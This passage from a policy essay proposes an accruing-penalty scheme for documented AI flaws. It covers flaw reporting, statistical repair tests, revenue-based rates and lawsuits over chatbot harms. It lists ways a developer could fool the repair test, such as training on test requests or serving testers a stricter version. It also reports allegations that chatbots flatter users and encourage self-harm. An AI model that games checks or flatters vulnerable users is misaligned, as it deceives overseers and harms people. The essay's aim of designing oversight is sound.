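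None of this evidence isolates the effect of accrual. CMS uses daily fines for more persistent and more dangerous violations, so a simple comparison of homes with daily and single fines could not separate the effect of the fine from the effect of the violation. The 2017 change might have allowed a better test, but the policy of punishing every harm began at about the same time, and the administration also suspended penalties under eight new rules for 18 months. No study appears to have compared how quickly homes made repairs under the two kinds of fine. Even a good study of the 2017 change would mostly measure the effect of backdating. To learn whether a growing fine makes homes repair known problems faster, researchers would need CMS to vary the fine for violations that continue after the inspection.

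### Companies that leave no record

Most companies in the table are there because their disputes lasted long enough to produce court rulings, press releases and news coverage. A company that repairs a violation a week after the first warning letter owes nothing and may leave no public record that it was ever under threat. If many companies do this, the table makes accruing penalties look less effective than they are. Air pollution records give some hint of how many do, since most plants in the data were never out of compliance. But the records don't show which plants feared the penalties and which would have complied anyway.

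Other omissions make penalties look stronger. Authorities and campaign groups like to announce successes, as ACM did when it attributed Apple's final changes to its first order. Violations that nobody discovers are missing, and DuPont's would be missing too if lawsuits had not revealed its documents. It is impossible to say which of these biases is larger.

Even with a complete list, it would be hard to separate the effects of pressures that arrive together, as penalties and court judgments did for both Microsoft and Meta. Eleven rows are far too few to separate four explanations, particularly as several may only work in combination. A better test would take every order that an authority issued with a growing penalty, including those that companies obeyed at once, and record when an independent check found the violation gone. Datatilsynet's domestic orders or OSHA's final citations could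 supply such a list, but nobody appears to have compiled one.

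## Designing an accruing penalty for a documented AI flaw

No published test shows whether Grok stopped undressing people after the Amsterdam ruling, and the court did not appoint anyone to run one. A penalty that grows daily needs reliable start and end dates, so most of the work of designing one for AI is in the testing. One workable design has seven steps, though a legislature could choose different time limits.

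| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Anyone who finds the flaw | No limit |
| Reproduction | An independent tester | 7 days |
| Notice | The authority (a regulator or court) | 2 days |
| Cure period | The developer | 14 days, or 3 if the flaw can do serious harm quickly |
| Accrual | Nobody; it starts automatically | Up to 120 days |
| Verified repair | The tester, using requests the developer has not seen | 5 days |
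| Reopening | The tester, through repeat checks | 12 months after the repair |

### From a report to a notice

A tester can reproduce a flaw only if the report describes it precisely. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, cybersecurity bodies and incident databases. Developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached it, for example through a website or another company's product. Most of the forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. The researchers built their own form, which has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and can send one report to several developers at once.

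A report that may lead to a penalty should also contain the exact requests, every output and the number of attempts. If five of 2,000 requests went wrong, the failure rate is 0.25%, which may be within the legal limit, but a report of only those five would not show this. The report should state whether the flaw is already public, because the cure period should be shorter for a flaw that strangers can copy from social media. Only two of the 12 systems include a question about this.

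An entry in an incident database should be able to prompt a test, but not start a penalty. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation, and a flaw as a condition or behaviour that makes a violation possible. A cluster of similar incidents can help an authority decide where to look, but it can't show how often a system fails, because a database does not record the millions of conversations in which nothing went wrong. The number of entries also depends on press attention.

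Suppose the law allows a failure rate of up to 0.5%. The tester first repeats the reported requests and then sends 100 new ones of the same kind. A system that only just meets the limit would still fail at least once in 100 requests about 39% of the time, so a single failure is weak evidence that the system is over the limit. It would fail five or more times in fewer than one in 5,000 tests, so if the tester sees five failures, the authority can be confident that the system is over the limit. Retesting also protects developers from mistaken or malicious reports.

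The tester should try the same requests on competing systems, and each developer whose system fails would get its own notice. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when those competitors' models could have the same flaw.

The notice includes the failed examples, the limit the developer has to meet, a description of the requests the tester will use, and the dates on which the penalty starts and rises. xAI received examples of Grok's output only the day before its hearing, and Microsoft complained for two years that it did not know what the Commission wanted. A developer that disputes the notice can ask for a quick hearing during the cure period.

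The length of the cure period should depend on what the developer can do in that time. In December 2025, state Attorneys General (2025) asked 13 AI companies, including OpenAI and xAI, to publish timelines for dealing with harmful outputs, such as responding to high-risk ones within 24 hours. A developer can switch something off in a day but can rarely retrain a model that quickly. Once the cure period ends, the penalty starts automatically. Clearview and OSHA-regulated employers owed nothing until officials took an extra step, which a busy authority may never take.

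### What counts as a repair

A chatbot or image generator's output is partly random, so the same request can be refused on one attempt and produce a forbidden image on the next. A developer that reruns the reported request and gets a refusal has learned very little.

A patch may also block only the reported wording, as in the example of the EU ban. This may happen without any intent to cheat, because the developer's engineers work from the examples they have.

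The developer may also retire the model before anyone rules on it. When Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users, many of the incidents in its complaint involved the model GPT-4o. According to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*, OpenAI had retired that model in February and said it had since added more advanced safety features. If an order names a particular model, the developer can end the penalty by replacing it with a new one that has the same flaw. The order should therefore cover the service people use, whatever model runs it. Replacing the model then counts as a repair if the new one passes the test, and the authority does not need to know how the developer fixed the problem.

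### The test on unseen requests

When the developer thinks it has fixed the flaw, the tester writes new requests of the kind the notice describes. If a system fails at a rate *q*, and each trial is independent of the others, the chance that it gets through 600 trials without a failure is

(1 − *q*)⁶⁰⁰.

At a failure rate of 0.5% this chance is about 5%. A clean result therefore puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.5%. (A quick way to find the bound is to divide three by the number of trials.)

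The test also often fails good systems. A system that fails once in 1,000 requests, a fifth of the limit, has only a 55% chance of getting through 600 trials without a failure. A longer test that allows a few failures is fairer. With 2,100 trials and at most five failures allowed, a system at the limit still has only a 5% chance of passing, but one that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 98% chance. For a flaw that a computer can check, the extra 1,500 trials cost little.

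The trials have to be independent in practice. Suppose the tester invents 30 situations and writes 20 versions of each. If the system either passes or fails all 20 versions of any given situation, the 600 trials provide only as much information as 30 independent ones. A result with no failures would then put the upper bound on the failure rate at nearly 10%.

A failure rate also depends on who is making the requests. The same filter might stop 99.9% of casual requests but only 90% of requests from people who have studied how to get round it, so the notice has to specify the mix of requests used to measure the rate. For the EU's ban on using AI to undress people in images, it would make sense to include simple rewordings but leave out attacks that require changing the system.

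A developer could exploit the test in several ways, most of which the authority can block:

- It could train its system on the test requests, so the tester should write new ones each time and keep them secret.
- It could give the tester a stricter version than the public gets, so the tester should use ordinary accounts that the developer can't recognise, on the app and website alike.
- It could submit the same unrepaired system again and again. A system at the limit has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

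The penalty can pause when the developer submits a repair, so the developer pays nothing for the tester's five days if the repair works. If the repair fails, the paused days are added back, which discourages repeated attempts because the developer gains nothing by submitting a repair that doesn't work.

Any method of judging the outputs will make mistakes. If a computer program checks them and misses half of the failures, a clean result in 600 trials supports a failure-rate limit no lower than 1%. False alarms may also cause a good system to fail the test. A person should therefore check everything the program flags and a sample of what it passes. That person should not gain from the result, as Offlimits would have gained from penalties against Grok.

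Repeat checks over the next 12 months show whether the flaw has returned, for instance with a new model. These checks should use a different standard. If the authority reopened the case whenever a system had more than five failures in 2,100 trials, the good system above would have about a 22% chance of at least one false alarm in 12 monthly checks. The authority should instead reopen the case only when the tester finds at least 17 failures, which a system at the limit would reach about 4% of the time. If the tester finds six to 16 failures, the result is inconclusive and the tester should repeat the test. When a case reopens, the penalty should resume at the rate it had reached, without a new cure period.

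### Switching the feature off

Some repairs take months, and a high penalty can't speed up a model's training. But a developer can usually disable the dangerous feature within hours. The penalty should stop accruing as soon as the tester confirms the feature is off, so the developer can work on a lasting repair without a deadline. It can switch the feature back on once the repair passes the test.

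If the penalty stops once the developer switches off the flawed feature, users are safe even though the flaw still exists, and the penalty has to outweigh what the feature earns. Suppose a chatbot's photo editing feature has a dangerous flaw and earns €300,000 a day. The penalty starts at €200,000 a day, and the developer sees an 80% chance of having to pay it. The expected penalty is €160,000 a day, so the developer keeps the feature running. If the rate doubles after 30 days, the expected penalty rises to €320,000 a day and the developer switches the feature off on day 31. To get it switched off at once, the authority would have to start above €375,000 a day. The rate for a dangerous flaw should therefore reflect what the whole feature earns, which is often far more than the developer earns from the flaw itself.

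### Setting the rate

The following table shows a penalty that starts at €200,000 a day and doubles every 30 days, for the same chatbot.

| Days after the cure period | Daily rate | Share of the chatbot's revenue | Total by the last day | Total at a flat €200,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | €200,000 | 10% | €6 million | €6 million |
| 31–60 | €400,000 | 20% | €18 million | €12 million |
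| 61–90 | €800,000 | 40% | €42 million | €18 million |
| 91–120 | €1.6 million | 80% | €90 million | €24 million |

If a developer gains €500,000 for each day it leaves the flaw in place, the flat penalty will never make fixing it worthwhile. The doubling penalty first exceeds this gain on day 61, when the expected charge rises to €640,000 a day. But over the first 60 days the developer gains €30 million and expects to pay €14.4 million in penalties, so waiting leaves it €15.6 million better off.

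The authority can remove that profit by also charging the developer for the economic benefit of the delay, as the EPA does in its settlements. The developer would then expect to pay another €24 million and to lose €8.4 million overall from a 60-day delay. At an 80% chance of enforcement, a starting rate of €200,000 a day outweighs a gain of up to €160,000 a day. If the authority also recovers the gain, the same rate outweighs a gain of up to €800,000 a day.

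This depends on good evidence. If the authority can prove only half of the gain, the second figure drops from €800,000 to about €267,000. The developer has the records that would show how a repair affected its revenue, and it does not want to hand them over. A law could let the authority estimate the gain and leave the developer to prove that the estimate is too high. The doubling rate still helps protect against a bad estimate.

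Revenue is a poor measure of what a company gains from delay, but it can help set the starting rate, because a flaw rarely earns a company more than the product it is in. A starting rate of 10% of the product's recent daily revenue would be €200,000 a day for this chatbot and €200 a day for a start-up's chatbot that brings in €2,000 a day. The start-up's total after 120 days would be €90,000. If the start-up were instead charged a fixed €200,000 a day, like the larger company, it would owe 100 times its daily revenue each day.

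The authority should base the penalty on worldwide revenue, since Apple's delay in the Netherlands also protected its commissions elsewhere. It should use revenue from the latest quarter, because a fast-growing developer may have earned far less the year before. A free product needs a different basis, such as its number of users multiplied by competitors' revenue per user. Otherwise a developer could owe nothing for a dangerous chatbot it gives away to win customers for another product.

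The penalty schedule ends after 120 days with an order to suspend the feature. A cap on the total without a suspension would have the same weakness as the Dutch orders, and a penalty that kept doubling would soon exceed what any company can pay. Under this schedule, the developer can owe at most €90 million plus its gain for the delay, a maximum that a court can judge in advance, and it cannot keep profiting from the feature without penalty after day 120.

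### Developers who prefer not to know

A penalty for documented flaws could make developers less willing to document them. A company might cut back its own testing, close researchers' accounts, or tell employees not to put concerns in writing. DuPont kept its evidence from the EPA for almost 20 years, and an accruing penalty would have given it one more reason to do so.

Starting the penalty when an outsider reports the flaw reduces this problem, because a developer that has avoided looking for a flaw gets no benefit once somebody else finds it. For flaws that only insiders can find, the law could give a developer that reports itself 30 days to fix the flaw instead of 14. If the developer hides the flaw, the penalty could run from the day it learned of it. The EPA's 1991 offer of reduced penalties brought in 11,000 reports, which suggests that leniency encourages reporting.

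Backdating alone is unlikely to be enough. If the developer in the first example, which gains €51,500 from each day of delay, hides its flaw for a year, it gains €18.8 million. If caught, it would owe €73 million even at the flat rate of €200,000 a day. Hiding the flaw is therefore profitable on average unless the chance of being caught is above about 26%. Few hidden flaws are that likely to be discovered without help from employees or outside researchers.

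Employees and outside researchers who report flaws need protection. The Attorneys General asked companies to set up channels for employees to raise concerns, and to let academics and civil society groups test systems before release and publish the results without the company's approval. Longpre and colleagues also consider it essential to give legal protection to researchers who act in good faith. Without it, a developer could respond to a valid report by suing the researcher for breaking the terms of service.

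### Small developers and open weights

Scaling the rate to revenue still leaves small developers with some burdens. A company with three engineers may spend a week answering a report that a large company would pass to a dedicated team, and Longpre and colleagues warn that smaller developers may find it harder to handle machine-readable reports. The authority could pay for the first tests and charge the developer only for tests repeated after a failed repair.

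A start-up that rents its model from a larger company may also be unable to fix the flaw. It can add a filter, change supplier or switch off the feature, and its liability should not exceed what those steps require. The tester should check whether the underlying model fails without the start-up's changes. If it does, the supplier should get a notice too, since fixing the model would protect the customers of every company that rents it.

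Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer can't recall those copies or make people install a corrected version. A daily penalty that lasted as long as copies circulated would never end, whatever the developer did, so it would give the developer no reason to act. The order should require only steps the developer can take, such as withdrawing the flawed version from its own pages, publishing a repaired one, and warning the websites and companies known to use the old one. The penalty stops once the developer has taken those steps. Each company that offers the old version to the public would be responsible for its own service.

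This treats open developers leniently. A company that runs its own image generator might owe €90 million for a flaw, while an open developer with the same flaw could end its penalty in a week by uploading a new file, even though the old file keeps producing the same images on thousands of computers. Every version of the accruing penalty has this problem, because it works only on violations the developer can still end.

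For open weights, most of the protection has to come from testing before release.

### Prohibited images

The design works best when people agree on what a failure looks like. Suppose an image generator undresses people in response to five of 100 test requests. The developer gets a notice with a cure period of only three days, because each image can do lasting damage. It turns off photo editing on the second day and owes nothing. Three weeks later it submits a new filter, which passes, and turns photo editing back on.

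The main difficulties are with the test. A ban that depends on consent is hard to test, as the Dutch order shows. The notice can solve this by defining a failure as an image made without any check for consent. Volunteers can then supply the test photographs.

Possessing sexual images of children can be a crime, even as evidence of a flaw. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems give any guidance about this. Their own form directs users to the proper authorities, instead of accepting a report, if the flaw involves such material. A penalty for generating these images therefore requires a tester with legal permission, such as a police laboratory or an authorised child-protection body. The tester could also check whether the system accepts the request and stop it before it draws the image, but this needs the developer's help, which makes the test less secret.

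A limit of 0.5% is also too generous here, because it would allow 500 images a day if users make 100,000 such requests. A limit of 0.01% would allow ten, but showing that a system meets it takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A program can run that many trials, and a developer whose system can't pass can still operate it without the feature.

A developer might respond to the penalty by making its filter refuse almost everything, even a parent's request to brighten a photograph of a birthday party, but it would lose customers. The tester could also send a few hundred innocent requests and publish how many the system refused, so that users can compare it with competing systems.

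### Replies to people in distress

The design is much harder to apply to what the states allege about ChatGPT. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports Iowa's allegation that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) adds that Iowa's petition cites a suit by parents who say ChatGPT told their teenage son it was safe to take a combination of drugs that killed him. No court has ruled on these claims.

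OpenAI answered that it has built protections for different ages that many other AI products lack. It added that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That is a good argument for limiting the failure rate instead of banning any failure, but it doesn't settle what the limit should be. Opsahl reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, and replied that the attorneys general refuse to. An authority that limited dangerous replies to 0.5% would be accepting some of them, and would have to defend that in public.

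The states describe a tendency that runs through many conversations. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports their argument that some of OpenAI's models flatter users and imitate human emotion, and that the company uses this to build dependency. In their letter the year before, the Attorneys General had traced such flattery to a common training method. When developers train a model on users' approval, such as thumbs-up clicks, the model can learn to agree with users even when they are angry or deluded. A filter can't remove this tendency, so the developer may have to retrain the model, which takes longer than 14 days.

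The developer may also earn money from the flaw. Florida claims that ChatGPT's tendency to affirm what users tell it makes them dependent and pushes them towards paid subscriptions (Quartz, 2026). If that is true, the gain from delaying a fix is spread across the product's revenue, and the authority could not easily separate it from what users pay because they like the chatbot.

Harmful replies can be harder to identify in a test than forbidden images, because two psychologists may disagree about whether a sympathetic reply encourages a delusion. If they wrongly label 2% of good replies as harmful, the test will record about 42 failures in 2,100 trials for a perfect chatbot, when it allows only five. The harm may also build up over weeks, so testing may require long conversations. At 50 user messages each, 2,100 conversations require 105,000 messages, and a simulated user may not behave like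 a person in a crisis.

Abrupt refusals are also dangerous, so the test has to count them as failures. A chatbot that ended the conversation whenever someone mentioned feeling hopeless would never give a harmful reply, but it would leave that person alone when they most needed help. The test also needs conversations in which someone is merely sad or is writing a novel about suicide, so that a developer can't pass by having the chatbot give every user a crisis line number.

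An accruing penalty could still cover the clearest part of the problem. The notice might specify that once a user says they intend to kill themselves, the chatbot must not describe a method, encourage them, or advise them to hide their intention from their family. Levy reports that Arizona alleges ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing information with parents, authorities or friends. Reviewers could agree on nearly all such cases, and a developer could add a safeguard for them without retraining the whole model.

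For flattery in general, reviewers could compare pairs of replies from the old and new versions without knowing which is which. If they prefer the new version in 60% of 400 pairs, it is very probably an improvement, because their individual mistakes largely cancel out. However, the new version may still be harmful if the old one was very bad. This evidence can show that a developer has done some work, but it is too weak to support a penalty that can reach €90 million.

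### Penalties per violation

The states are seeking penalties per violation, not per day. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports penalties of up to $40,000 in Iowa, $50,000 in Nebraska under a law on services used by minors, and $5,000 in Idaho. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) seeks up to $10,000 for each violation that OpenAI knew or should have known was unfair or deceptive.

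A per-violation penalty can also grow with time, if each new user or conversation counts as a violation. But nobody knows in advance how a court will count. Florida can collect up to $10,000 for a misleading advertisement if the court treats it as one violation, or up to $10 billion if the court counts each of a million users who saw it. A developer deciding whether to pay for a repair therefore can't tell what another month of delay will cost, and may well assume that the parties will settle for a sum that hardly depends on the length of the delay. A daily rate set in a notice is much smaller than $10 billion, but the developer can calculate the cost of delay from it and budget accordingly.

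### Suspension orders

Several states want courts to stop some of OpenAI's work. On 28 September, Florida asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight (Jones, 2026, *Florida asks court to bar OpenAI from developing new models*). The same motion would keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). Radar Digital reports that Iowa and Idaho want to restrict tests of advanced models until independent experts have verified the safeguards. The states filed separately so that local juries would hear the cases, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

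A suspension, like the orders that close American mines, protects people from the first day and requires no estimate of anyone's gain. It is better than an accruing penalty when a flaw can kill people within days, or when the developer has no assets the authority can seize but depends on local internet providers or app stores that will obey an order. But it does much more harm if the authority is wrong. Keeping minors off ChatGPT would end their homework help along with the dangerous conversations, and OpenAI says nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity. A judge who can't impose something less drastic, such as an accruing penalty, may do nothing.

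A suspension's scope matters more than its length. Barring new models could delay a repair, because the safer replacement for a flawed model is usually a newer one. Florida's request allows development under outside oversight, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Keeping minors off the service is closer to switching off a feature, since it protects one group and leaves the developer free to make repairs. The suspension after day 120 should be similarly limited to the feature or group of users for which the system keeps failing its test.

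### Liability

An accruing penalty doesn't compensate the people a flaw has already hurt, so they need to sue. Bernard and Hendrix report that a group that had already brought a dozen lawsuits filed four more against OpenAI on the same day the states sued. Liability also covers harm done before anyone reported the flaw, when no penalty was accruing. If developers expected to pay for all the harm their systems do, they would look for flaws themselves, and an authority would have less need to press them to fix flaws quickly.

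Developers usually expect to pay for only part of the harm their flaws cause. Suppose a flaw injures one person every ten days, and 20% of victims sue, prove the cause and collect €2 million each. The developer's expected liability is €40,000 a day, less than the €51,500 a day it gains in the first example by not repairing the flaw. Adding a daily penalty of €20,000, with an 80% chance of enforcement, would raise the expected cost to €56,000 a day and make the repair worthwhile. The share of victims who succeed may be particularly low for chatbots, because a company can argue that a user who took his own life was already ill. The payments may also come years later, as they did for DuPont.

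An accruing penalty and a lawsuit over the same flaw can strengthen each other. In his complaint against OpenAI, Florida Attorney General Uthmeier claims negligence, defective design and failure to warn, and argues that the company could have used feasible alternative designs. A tester's report would help prove such claims by showing what the system did and when the developer learned of it. A repair that passed the test would show that a safer design was possible.

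That evidence also makes a notice more expensive for the developer than the penalty itself. A company facing hundreds of lawsuits might fight a valid notice for months rather than create a record that every plaintiff could use. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by specifying that a prompt repair is not itself evidence of fault, while still letting victims use the original report. The developer would then have little to lose from the record if it fixed the flaw within the cure period. If it waited, victims' lawyers could use the record to prove how long it had known about the flaw.
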